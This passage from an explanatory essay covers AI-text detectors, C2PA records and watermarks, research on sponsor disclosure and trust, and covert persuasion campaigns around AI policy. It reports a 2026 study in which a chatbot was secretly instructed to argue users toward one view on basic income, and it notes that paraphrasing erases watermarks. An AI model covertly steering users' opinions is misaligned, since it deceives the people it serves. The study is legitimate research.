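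Newer detectors, including Pangram, are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine text. A developer can take a human restaurant review, have a model write another of the same length about the same restaurant, and train the detector to tell them apart. The detector then learns differences in style rather than subject. It gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed machine text.

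Early detectors of AI-written text performed badly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company withdrew it six months later. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The detectors made hardly any mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

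Detectors have improved a lot since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared several in 2025 and found that Pangram's false-positive and false-negative rates were close to zero on longer passages. Johnston also thinks Pangram's claim of a near-zero false-positive rate is credible. But a test on one collection of texts may not predict the error rate on another, such as short posts by people writing in their third language. Newer models may also write differently from those in the test.

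People also guess wrong without detection software. Willison (2026) writes that many readers assume AI wrote his blog, perhaps because he writes about AI and has a text-replacement tool that inserts em dashes.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false accusations if machine-written text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, and a forum runs it on 1,000 posts. The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, meaning how common machine-written posts are on the forum to begin with:

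| | If 10% of posts are machine-written | If 1% are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine posts correctly flagged | 95 of 100 | 9.5 of 10 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 18 of 900 | 19.8 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 32% |

The detector's likelihood ratio is 95/2, or 47.5, in both columns, so a flag is strong evidence in either. But at a base rate of 1%, the odds that a post is machine-written start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 47.5 still leaves them below even.

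Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching the last few machine posts. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 human post in 10,000, about 99% of its flags would be right even at the 1% base rate. A small error rate can still harm many people at a large institution. In 2023, Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector after calculating that, at a 1% false-positive rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before.

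The Acutus results don't have this problem. If humans had written all 94 articles, a detector with a 2% false-positive rate should have flagged about two of them, but Pangram flagged 91, too many to explain by chance. An unusual house style might have caused the same error repeatedly, but the "Generate Story Draft" button makes this unlikely.

Detectors also tend to flag the wrong people. They may catch an honest author who asks a model to smooth out a paragraph but miss a covert campaign that pays someone to rewrite its text.

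### Signed records and watermarks

Software that makes or edits a file can attach a record of how it did so, which avoids the need to guess from style. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program records what created the file and what changes it made, including any use of AI. It then computes a short fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. If someone later alters the file without updating the record, a checker can detect that the fingerprint no longer matches.

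A file's provenance record is easy to lose. Many websites strip it when a user uploads the file, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. Copying an article's words into an email usually loses it too. Most files never had such a record, so a missing one is hardly evidence of anything.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a scheme for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two lists before each word, and the model picks more often from one of them. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the words from the favoured list. If the lists are equal in size, about 100 of every 200 words in ordinary text should come from that list. A 200-word passage with 140 of them would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tries. Google uses a different scheme, SynthID, for text from Gemini.

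Watermark detection becomes unreliable in short texts, and translating a passage or having another model paraphrase it can erase the watermark. A watermark also identifies only text from models that use it. Anyone who wants to avoid one can run an open-weights model on their own computer.

Neither method can reveal a sponsor. If a mother films herself reading SM4's sample script about China, a C2PA record could correctly certify that a real camera filmed her and that nobody altered the video, but it wouldn't show that Build American AI was the sponsor. The methods also don't test whether a claim is true. A press office can sign a false statement, and a watermarked summary of a METR report may be accurate.

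### People who write with AI

Michael Chen was apparently a false identity, with no real person for Calvin to question. A safety researcher who asks a model to fix her grammar is a different case, because she chose the argument and can defend it. A detector might flag the text in both cases, but readers need to know whether a real person holds the views in it and will answer for them.

Publications have different rules on writing with AI. The Wall Street Journal lets opinion writers use it without disclosing it, according to *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Its readers therefore can't assume that the writer of an opinion piece chose every word. Willison lets AI proofread his blog, but he himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I".

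LessWrong, a forum with a lot of writing on AI safety, has a stricter rule. Authors must put AI-written text in a labelled block that names the model. They can use AI for research, transcription or suggested edits to scattered sentences without a label, but if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs, they must put the result in a block. One moderator said the purpose is "to maintain speech as testimony". Posts often include remarks such as "I was surprised by X", which is evidence only if the author really was surprised. Another moderator cared more about authors vouching that each sentence is worth reading.

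Some authors objected. One, who dictates drafts and has Google's Gemini tidy them up, thought readers would take the block as a sign to ignore posts that had been popular. He suggested promising instead that he stood by the text as if he had written it himself. The first moderator replied that people are bad at judging whether that is true. Another commenter unintentionally illustrated this point. He had defended a long series of posts he was producing from dictation with Claude's help, but when he reread the cleaned-up transcripts, he found them "basically useless" and rewrote them by hand. He blamed his dictation more than Claude.

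Another objection was that the rule requires a label on carefully checked AI prose but not on a post that repeats an AI's research errors in the author's own words. This criticism is fair if readers mainly want to know whether a post is right, but the rule makes more sense if they want to know whose judgement they are getting.

The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it heavily. In July the forum switched to automatic labels based on Pangram's score, ranging from no label to "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries leniently, so some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled, and authors can dispute a label.

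The moderators had already been using Pangram to settle doubtful cases and called it "remarkably accurate", a judgment based on their experience rather than a measured error rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged an author who didn't complain, the moderators could easily have counted the case as a success.

Readers can also miss labels. Several LessWrong users said they could barely distinguish the AI block from the surrounding text, and one who reads the site through a feed reader didn't see the block's formatting at all.

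## How the source of research and warnings affects trust

Telling readers who paid for a study helps only if they notice the information and weigh it sensibly. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same research with different sponsors. Most of the experiments concern food, drugs or economics, and their results differ on how much the sponsor matters.

### Food research with a company partner

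In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are harmful. The plan named one or more of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the nonprofit Union of Concerned Scientists. Each participant saw one of the 15 possible partnerships at random and rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly they expected the partners to conduct the research.

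Including Kellogg's lowered the 526 participants' ratings by an average of 0.92 points. In a second experiment, 627 people considered research on possible health benefits of genetically modified grain, and including Kellogg's lowered their ratings by 0.73 points. Including the nonprofit raised ratings by 0.41 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, while including the university made no statistically significant difference.

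In the trans-fat experiment, adding respectable partners only partly offset the effect of Kellogg's involvement. Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 for expected fairness. Adding all three other partners raised the score to 4.56, but the same three without Kellogg's scored 5.29. People who expected less fairness were also less willing to use the results in choosing their own diet and less likely to want the government to pay attention to them.

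A further 222 people described a partnership in their own words. 77% said something negative when the partnership included Kellogg's, compared with 28% when it didn't. One wrote that a food company's involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption".

Participants were judging research that nobody had done yet, so they had little to base their judgment on except the partners' names. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't correctly identify the partners, so the results describe people who noticed who was involved, which many ordinary readers don't.

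### Doctors reading about drug trials

Doctors can judge a trial by its methods as well as its sponsor. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave summaries of three trials of invented drugs to 269 American internists, out of 503 they had approached, according to NEJM Clinician. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial's methods were and in what they said about funding. Some named no funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and others named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

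The doctors recognised good methods, but company funding reduced their willingness to prescribe nearly as much as poor methods did. MDedge reports that they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one, and 32% less likely if a company had paid for the trial than if the summary named no funder. They were half as willing to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. Their scepticism about company funding was about the same for rigorous and sloppy trials.

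Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published the experiment, doubted that the scepticism was justified. He pointed out that researchers with NIH funding also have incentives, including promotion and recognition, to produce trials that change medical practice (BioCentury). But a striking result in either direction can bring a researcher recognition, whereas a company usually wants results that favour its own drug.

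The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* partly defends the doctors. A reader can't tell from a summary whether a company withheld data or never published its other trials. If companies do these things more often than other funders, it is rational to trust their trials less, even when the visible methods are equally good. The article adds that a list of scandals doesn't show how much more often companies do them.

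Two European experiments found no clear penalty. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners one summary of a real company-funded trial, drawn from a set of 75. A third of the doctors saw no information about money, a third saw the company's name, and a third saw the name and the authors' financial ties. All rated their confidence in the trial's conclusions from 0 to 10. Compared with no information, the company's name alone raised confidence by 0.2 points, and the name with the financial ties lowered it by 0.4. Either difference could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect, and its results are compatible with a fall of 1.3 points when doctors saw both the name and the ties.

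In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference too small to be meaningful. Yet when asked whether a drug company can influence study results, their average agreement was 8.0 out of 10. They found the trial less credible when the new drug had worked (4.29) than when it had done no better than an existing one (5.10).

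The studies' designs may explain some of the disagreement. Each American doctor read three summaries with different funding information, which made the funding hard to overlook. The Europeans read one each and didn't know that the researchers were interested in funding. Some may have missed the disclosure, and others may have assumed that a company had paid for the research anyway. People normally come across research in a way closer to the European design, without anything drawing their attention to the funding.

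### Which conflicts cost the most trust

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, a University of Chicago working paper, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 Americans and two groups of academic economists. About 18% of the 3,051 leading economists they contacted responded, as did 8% of the 12,336 other economists. Respondents read nine short descriptions of findings, seven of them in economics, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned something about the author or the data and said how it changed their trust.

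Learning of a conflict cut trust in the economics findings by about 30% on average. The fall was 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. These percentages depend on how the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers. They counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall, and other choices would have given a different average. Comparisons between conflicts are safer:

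| What respondents learned | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before publication | −52% |
| The author had taken a $1 million consulting fee from an interested company | −44% |
| The author, who found that chief executives are underpaid, was seeking a seat on company boards | −42% |
| The author had taken a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
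| The author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company in a similar case | −36% |
| A Republican donor had reached a conclusion that suits Republicans | −32% |
| The data were proprietary, and the result suited the industry | −27% |
| The data were proprietary, and the result did not suit the industry | −13% |
| The author had already written a book taking the same view | −12% |
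| The data were public | +4% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived its right to review the paper | +12% |

Raising an author's fee from $10,000 to $1 million made surprisingly little difference to respondents' trust. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents mainly suspect authors of motivated reasoning, or persuading themselves of a convenient conclusion, rather than of selling results. An author who sold results would presumably do more for the larger fee.

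Control over publication mattered more to these respondents than any payment. If readers of AI research react the same way, METR's October 2026 review may have lost much of its credibility because Anthropic held a veto over it, even though Anthropic didn't use it.

Economists were also more forgiving of their own field. When the author of a paper on a financial trading strategy had taken $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among finance economists and 36% among economists who study competition between companies. When a paid expert witness wrote about a supermarket merger, trust fell by 23% among the competition economists and 39% among the finance economists.

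Barrios and colleagues conclude that experts underestimate the bias of their closest colleagues. They reject the alternative explanation that experts expect more conflicts in their own field, because experts didn't trust its results less to begin with. But outsiders might exaggerate the bias in a field they don't know well, and the survey doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. AI researchers who have worked with frontier companies could similarly underestimate the bias that comes with company money, and safety researchers could underestimate the bias that comes with money from safety donors.

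### Trust in AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists, even when no one mentions who funds them. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analysed national surveys that asked the same 13 questions about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in February 2025, while scientists in general scored 3.56. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in late 2023. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, much closer to the 3.91 for scientists in general. Their lowest score, 2.33, was for whether their work avoids unintended consequences.

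People mostly accept that AI scientists are competent, but are less sure that these scientists are careful or share the public's values. The ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even though more people started using AI, so familiarity didn't improve them.

Political differences were unusually small. Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. But the last of these surveys took place six months before Leading the Future launched, so it can't show whether the 2026 campaigns have widened the gap.

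Respondents rated "AI scientists" as one group, whoever employed them. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, working with the accounting firm KPMG, did compare institutions in a 2022 survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries. People had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI in the public's interest. They had the least in governments and companies, and about a third lacked confidence in each. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT, so the levels of confidence are out of date, though the ranking may still hold.

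Suspicion about scientists' financial motives can also make a scientific consensus less persuasive. People usually become more favourable to a position when they learn that most scientists hold it. In a study on cultured meat, Eom and Choy found that this effect was weaker among people who had read about scientists' financial motives, because they trusted the scientists less. Reading about scientists' wish to help society made no difference. Physics World's *Motivation is key to the public’s trust in science, study reveals* reports on a study of nearly 1,000 people in which a scientist's perceived motives affected how credible the scientist seemed.

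That asymmetry makes a sincere warning harder to defend, since evidence of good intentions may affect trust less than evidence of a financial stake. Kimin Eom told ANU Reporter (2024) that people could start to associate AI research with industry interests because technology companies are putting billions into AI. This is a forecast, not one of his findings. If he is right, even the survey in which most AI researchers wanted safety research prioritized more may persuade fewer people.

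### Testing who delivers a warning

None of these experiments varied who delivers a warning about AI, and their results don't easily apply to such warnings. Readers know which result a food company would prefer, but an AI company might gain from either a reassurance or a warning. The closest comparison is the ride-sharing question in the economics survey, where respondents' trust fell by 27% when proprietary data supported the industry and by 13% when the data went against it. People may therefore be less suspicious of a company when its findings are unwelcome to it, but still not trust it fully.

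An experiment on AI would give each participant one short statement, for example that a new model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. The wording would stay the same, but the speaker would be the company that built the model, a rival company, a university scientist, a government evaluator or a safety nonprofit. Half the participants would instead read a reassurance from one of the same speakers, which makes ten groups. Participants would say separately whether they believed the statement, whether they thought the speaker believed it, and whether they supported a particular rule. A single question about "trust" would miss these differences, since many people could think a chief executive is sincere but mistaken.

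The most useful comparison would be between how much trust a warning loses when it comes from the company and how much a reassurance loses. The two losses should be similar if the public sees warnings as marketing, but the warning should lose much less if the public sees them as admissions. Researchers would need roughly 800 people in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small gap of 0.2 standard deviations. They should ask participants at the end who the speaker was, but keep those who had forgotten in the analysis, since many real readers forget too.

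Even this experiment would measure only how readers react. To learn whether they react correctly, researchers would have to use checkable claims, such as old predictions about what a model would be able to do.

### Whether the discount is the right size

A fall in trust after a disclosure understates how much readers discount conflicted research, because some of them already suspected a conflict. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

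discount = r ÷ (1 − λ(1 − r))

Here r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. The researchers set λ to 0.39, the share of recent papers in a leading economics journal with some potential conflict. With their overall figure of 0.28 for r, the discount is 39%, so a conflicted paper is worth 61% of an otherwise identical one.

Suppose readers would give an independent paper 100 points of trust and a conflicted one 61. If they expect 39% of papers to have a conflict, their trust starts at about 85 points before any disclosure and falls to 61 when they learn of one, a 28% drop. But if they assume that 90% of drug trials have a company behind them, their trust starts at 65 and drops by only 6%. This might be why the French doctors barely reacted. A disclosure can therefore change almost nothing because readers have already discounted the work heavily,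 as they may with a safety report that has Anthropic's name on the cover.

Barrios and colleagues combined 53 medical articles and found that the odds of a result favouring the sponsor were 1.39 times as high in company-sponsored studies as in independent ones. At that ratio, if half of independent studies were favourable, about 58% of sponsored ones would be. The Cochrane review found a similar funding effect.

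We can work out roughly what discount that justifies. Imagine 100 claims, of which 60 are true. Independent studies confirm 48 of the true ones and, by mistake, 2 of the false ones, so 48 of their 50 favourable results (96%) are right. Sponsorship then adds 8 favourable results, taken evenly from the studies that would otherwise have failed. About 2 of the 8 would concern true claims and 6 would concern false ones. Now about 50 of 58 favourable results are right, or 86%, which is about 10% less than 96%. The same calculation for other kinds of research gives very different answers:

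| Research | Favourable results per 100 sponsored studies, against 50 for independent ones | Share of them that are right | Justified discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised drug trials | 56 | 88% | 8% |
| All the medical research combined | 58 | 86% | 10% |
| Observational medical studies | 96 | 62% | 36% |
| Central-bank papers on whether the banks' own bond-buying raised output | 100 | 60% | 38% |

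On these assumptions, 39% is about right for a sponsor whose studies always come out in its favour. Readers learn nothing when such a sponsor reports a favourable result, so they stay at their initial 60%. For a randomised drug trial, 39% is far too much.

The comparison is rough. The surveyed discount comes from economics and depends on how "somewhat" and "seriously" are converted into percentages. The medical figures may overstate bias, since companies might pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work. They may also understate it, because they count favourable results without measuring how much those results are exaggerated. On a standardised scale, central-bank authors estimated an effect on output of 0.28, while unaffiliated authors estimated 0.11.

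People may also discount research with conflicts of interest less in their work than when a survey asks them about conflicts. Barrios and colleagues describe a study by Leuz and colleagues in which medical articles that disclosed industry ties were 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a University of Chicago list of important research for family doctors. They suggest that the people who compiled the list may have been reluctant to snub powerful authors. In their own data on two economics journals, papers with conflicts were cited about as often as papers without them.

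The problem with the discount for company funding therefore seems to be where people apply it, more than how large it is. Randomised trials leave a sponsor less room to influence the result than observational studies do, so readers should trust them more. But the doctors in Kesselheim's study discounted company-funded research by about the same amount at every level of rigour, and specialists discounted it least in the field where their opinion counts most. For AI, the discount should likewise be smaller when outsiders can rerun the company's test.

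### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser's advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, cited by Besley and colleagues, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers may feel that giving fair warning frees them to exaggerate, or they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

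Readers can also mistake candour for reliability. The Incidental Economist mentions studies in which patients trusted their doctors more after the doctors disclosed conflicts of interest. An AI company that admits its financial interest at the top of a safety report might gain trust in the same way, although the admission doesn't improve the tests.

A public record of payments doesn't necessarily discourage them either. American drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors, and the reports are published in a searchable database. Joseph Ross, who co-wrote a study of those payments, told The Hospitalist that supporters had expected the publicity to make doctors less likely to accept money. The study found that 74.2% of haematologists and oncologists had taken some. The oncologist Aaron Mitchell suggested in MDedge's *Greater Transparency of Oncologists’ Pharma Relationships Needed*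 (2024) that exposing the payments may have had a perverse effect. Doctors might, for example, look up their colleagues, see that nearly everyone takes money, and stop worrying about it.

The opposite danger is that disclosure discredits sound work. Kesselheim worried that scepticism could slow advances in care, because doctors might ignore good evidence for a useful drug. In AI, a reader who dismisses everything a company funds would also dismiss accurate reports of dangerous behaviour.

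Readers who think that many authors hide their conflicts of interest will trust every paper less, including those by independent researchers with nothing to hide. Among the economists in the Chicago survey, 78% said their own past disclosures had been adequate, and another 17% said they mostly had been. Only 2% said without qualification that disclosures across their profession had been adequate.

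Barrios and colleagues want journals to enforce disclosure and publish the agreements under which companies share data. When respondents learned that a company had given up its right to review a paper, trust rose by 23% among ordinary economists and 19% among leading ones, but by only 3% among the public, which could be due to chance. An AI company that gave up its veto over outside reviews might likewise gain trust among specialists long before it did among the public.

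## What covert messaging and accusations of it do to opinion

People can discount a sponsored message only if they know it is sponsored, and covert campaigns try to hide this. These campaigns may still change few minds, even when they are expensive and well hidden.

### Fake grassroots sites and planted comments

In an experiment on global warming, people used the websites of either fake or genuine grassroots groups. Those who used the fake groups' sites became less certain about what causes global warming and how far humans are responsible. A sponsor may want only this kind of doubt, as the tobacco companies did. But the two kinds of site argued for different things, so comparing them mainly shows that people were swayed by what they read, not how much hiding the sponsor helped.

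Another experiment, on corporate front groups with misleading names, came closer to testing the effect of disguise. The groups' campaigns improved public opinion until people learned that the names were meant to mislead, and then opinion turned against the sponsors.

Many covert accounts work by replying to other people's posts, as the pro-Nvidia network did. Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl tested planted comments in an experiment summarised by EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project against pro-Kremlin disinformation. Participants saw invented Facebook previews of news stories about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the 2016 US election and the use of toxic gas in Syria. Each preview came with two comments doubting that Russia (or, in the Syrian story, the Syrian government) was responsible. The comments changed some participants' opinions and made participants less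 certain of their views.

Some participants had read a warning first. The warning did little good if it was only a general one about manipulation, or if it rebutted arguments other than the ones in the comments. A warning that rebutted the exact arguments in the comments did help, but the protection was gone within two weeks.

EU vs Disinfo has a stake in the conclusion that disinformation works, and the researchers used its material to write the comments. Its summary omits how much opinions changed, so the experiment is better evidence that planted comments can influence people than that the influence is large. The researchers also showed participants comments they might have scrolled past at home.

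### Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a hidden message when people are left to come across it themselves. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

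In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the normal chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, a result right at the edge of statistical significance. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated their question on paying everyone $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot proposal. Covert persuasion shifted 1% of the vote on it, and the open conversation shifted 21%. The 1% figure has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

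The main problem was that basic income rarely came up in conversations with the chatbot. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested topics to the service, but by the end 40% of the group still hadn't encountered it.

That doesn't explain the whole gap. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard it because of the instructions, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. More mentions didn't seem to help either. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest,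 but were no more persuaded.

Compared with the control group, the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, which is bad for a company that sells a chatbot.

A paid video about AI can raise the subject immediately, whereas this chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment, so another test in the same study is a closer comparison. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can have a noticeable effect when people are sure to encounter it. But a conversation that people are paid to have holds their attention far better than a video they can swipe away. A mother whom followers have watched for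 years may also be more persuasive than a chatbot, or less so if she suddenly starts talking about China. These results therefore don't measure how much SM4's videos change opinion.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, so a covert campaign on a more divisive subject should be less effective. But the chatbot was deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just giving it instructions. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

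Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety donor, funded the research. A donor worried about AI might have preferred a more alarming result, so the funding gives less reason to doubt this finding.

A week before the study appeared, Tadepalli (2026) had reached a similar view in a different way. He wrote in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI models now out-argue champion debaters in experiments, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion working in the real world. This lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that covert campaigns work than to doubt that open ones do, because the most successful covert campaigns would be hard to see.

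### What votes and polls can show

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same count, while *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (Tom's Hardware) reports 45 measures. In Ohio, which had 21 of the 41, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other communities banned all data centres.

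These places aren't a random sample of America, because a question about data centres is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry about one. But opposition extends beyond them. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell also reports, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

The results can't show whether the campaigns worked, because we don't know how people would have voted without them. The industry's allies had spent money on making people like data centres. Fake accounts linked to China had posted against data centres, although OpenAI found no sign that their posts had spread far. Even if a town voted 60 to 40 for a ban, the industry's advertising might have reduced support from 65%, or done nothing at all. Hostile posts might have raised it from 59%.

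The votes have plenty of other explanations. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. Much of their work came before the 2026 campaigns.

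A vote against a data centre isn't necessarily a vote against AI either, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still object to the noise of a cooling system next door. So we can learn very little from these votes about how many people fear extinction.

Polls about harm from AI are more relevant, but comparing polls from before and after a campaign raises the same problem. If more people are worried after a year of advertising, they may have seen the advertisements, lost work or read about an accident. Comparing places would help. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements, for example, went first to five states. If worry had risen by 6 points in those states and by 5 points elsewhere (invented figures), the advertisements might have caused the extra point. But this assumes that without the advertisements, opinion in the five states would have changed as it did elsewhere, which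 is doubtful if the institute picked them for political reasons.

A 1-point effect would also be very hard to detect. Two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51%, each poll would need about 39,000 people. An ordinary poll could therefore miss an effect as large as the one Velez and colleagues estimated for covert persuasion, even though an effect that size could decide a close election.

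Sponsors could get a much better answer by choosing at random which towns see their advertisements, then comparing opinion in those towns with opinion in the others.

### How exposure can hurt honest groups

A covert campaign that persuades nobody can still do damage when someone exposes it. *Poisoning the Well* reports two experiments in which people learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front, for a corporation in one experiment and a think tank in the other. In both, trust in advocacy groups overall fell, including groups that had done nothing wrong.

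The organisation that gets caught also suffers. Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, gave people descriptions of lobbying and found that they considered an astroturfing organisation barely trustworthy, and even less so when the practice seemed common.

If this applies to AI, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition's emails may have made people trust real parents' groups less. A child-safety organisation that writes to strangers may now have to explain that OpenAI isn't behind it. Honest groups that want regulation could suffer in the same way if people conclude that Humans First hid its founders. Companies that lobby under their own names have less to lose, because nobody mistook them for volunteers. A sponsor could therefore benefit even after being caught, if distrust hurts its grassroots opponents more than it hurts the sponsor. *Poisoning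 the Well* didn't test whether sponsors benefit in this way, and it wasn't about AI.

The "John Doomer" account, which impersonated the other side, could discredit people who worry about AI for as long as readers believed it was real. Once exposed, it would be more likely to discredit whoever ran it. But anyone who saw the original post and missed the correction would keep the first impression.

### Warnings that make people doubt true claims

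Warnings about manipulation can also increase scepticism more broadly. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw mock Facebook posts containing fact checks, tips on judging the news, or reports about misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims about politics.

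Most of the posts made Americans less likely to believe false claims, but in both the United States and Poland most also made people more sceptical of true ones. The results in Hong Kong were in a similar direction but weren't statistically significant. In the United States, fact checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11.

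People see many more true claims than false ones, so a fact check can reduce belief in true claims more in total, even if it reduces belief in each false claim more. Imagine a reader who sees 100 claims, of which 10 are false. If the fact check lowers belief by 0.35 points for each false claim and 0.11 points for each true one, the total drop is 3.5 points for the false claims and 9.9 for the true ones. These totals treat all mistakes as equally serious, but they often aren't. Believing one false claim about a medicine could do more harm than doubting several true ones about a celebrity.

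Of these posts, the tips on spotting biased news come closest to discussing who paid for a message. In the United States, they made people somewhat more sceptical of true claims and didn't significantly reduce belief in false ones. Articles about hidden sponsors, including this one, could have the same effect.

But the effects, good and bad, had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later. Most of the posts also left trust in institutions such as science and the media unchanged. The experiments didn't test warnings about AI, and people who read about fake accounts every week might react differently from people who saw two posts once.

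Precise corrections worked better than general warnings in both this study and the one on planted comments. Fact checks were the only posts that made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones. For the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, this suggests telling readers both that Republicans sponsored the bill and that someone may have paid the influencers.

### Dismissing real opposition

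Exposing a few fake accounts can also give people an excuse to ignore everyone who shares the views those accounts posted. If 50 fake accounts and 9,950 real people complain about data centres online, a politician who calls the complaints Chinese propaganda is wrong about 99.5% of them. News stories about a foreign influence campaign may also reach more people than the campaign did, if hardly anyone saw its posts.

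People who cite OpenAI's report on the China-linked accounts can easily leave out the company's admission that Americans already had these concerns.

Fake accounts can't vote, so the opposition in the November ballots can't have consisted only of bots. They could still have persuaded some of the people who did vote, but turning a 45% vote for a ban into a 55% vote would require shifting opinion by 10 points, ten times the estimated effect of eight weeks with the covertly biased chatbot. This comparison is rough because posts and chatbots work differently. Still, it makes foreign accounts an unlikely explanation for 40 results out of 41, especially when residents had electricity bills to worry about.

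Sincere supporters of the industry face the same kind of dismissal. Now that Model Republic has exposed Urban Legend's tracked links, critics may assume that anyone who praises chip sales to China is paid to do so. Someone who was never paid has no document to prove it, and a denial won't help much, because a paid influencer could deny it too.

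## How a reader can check a piece of AI risk commentary

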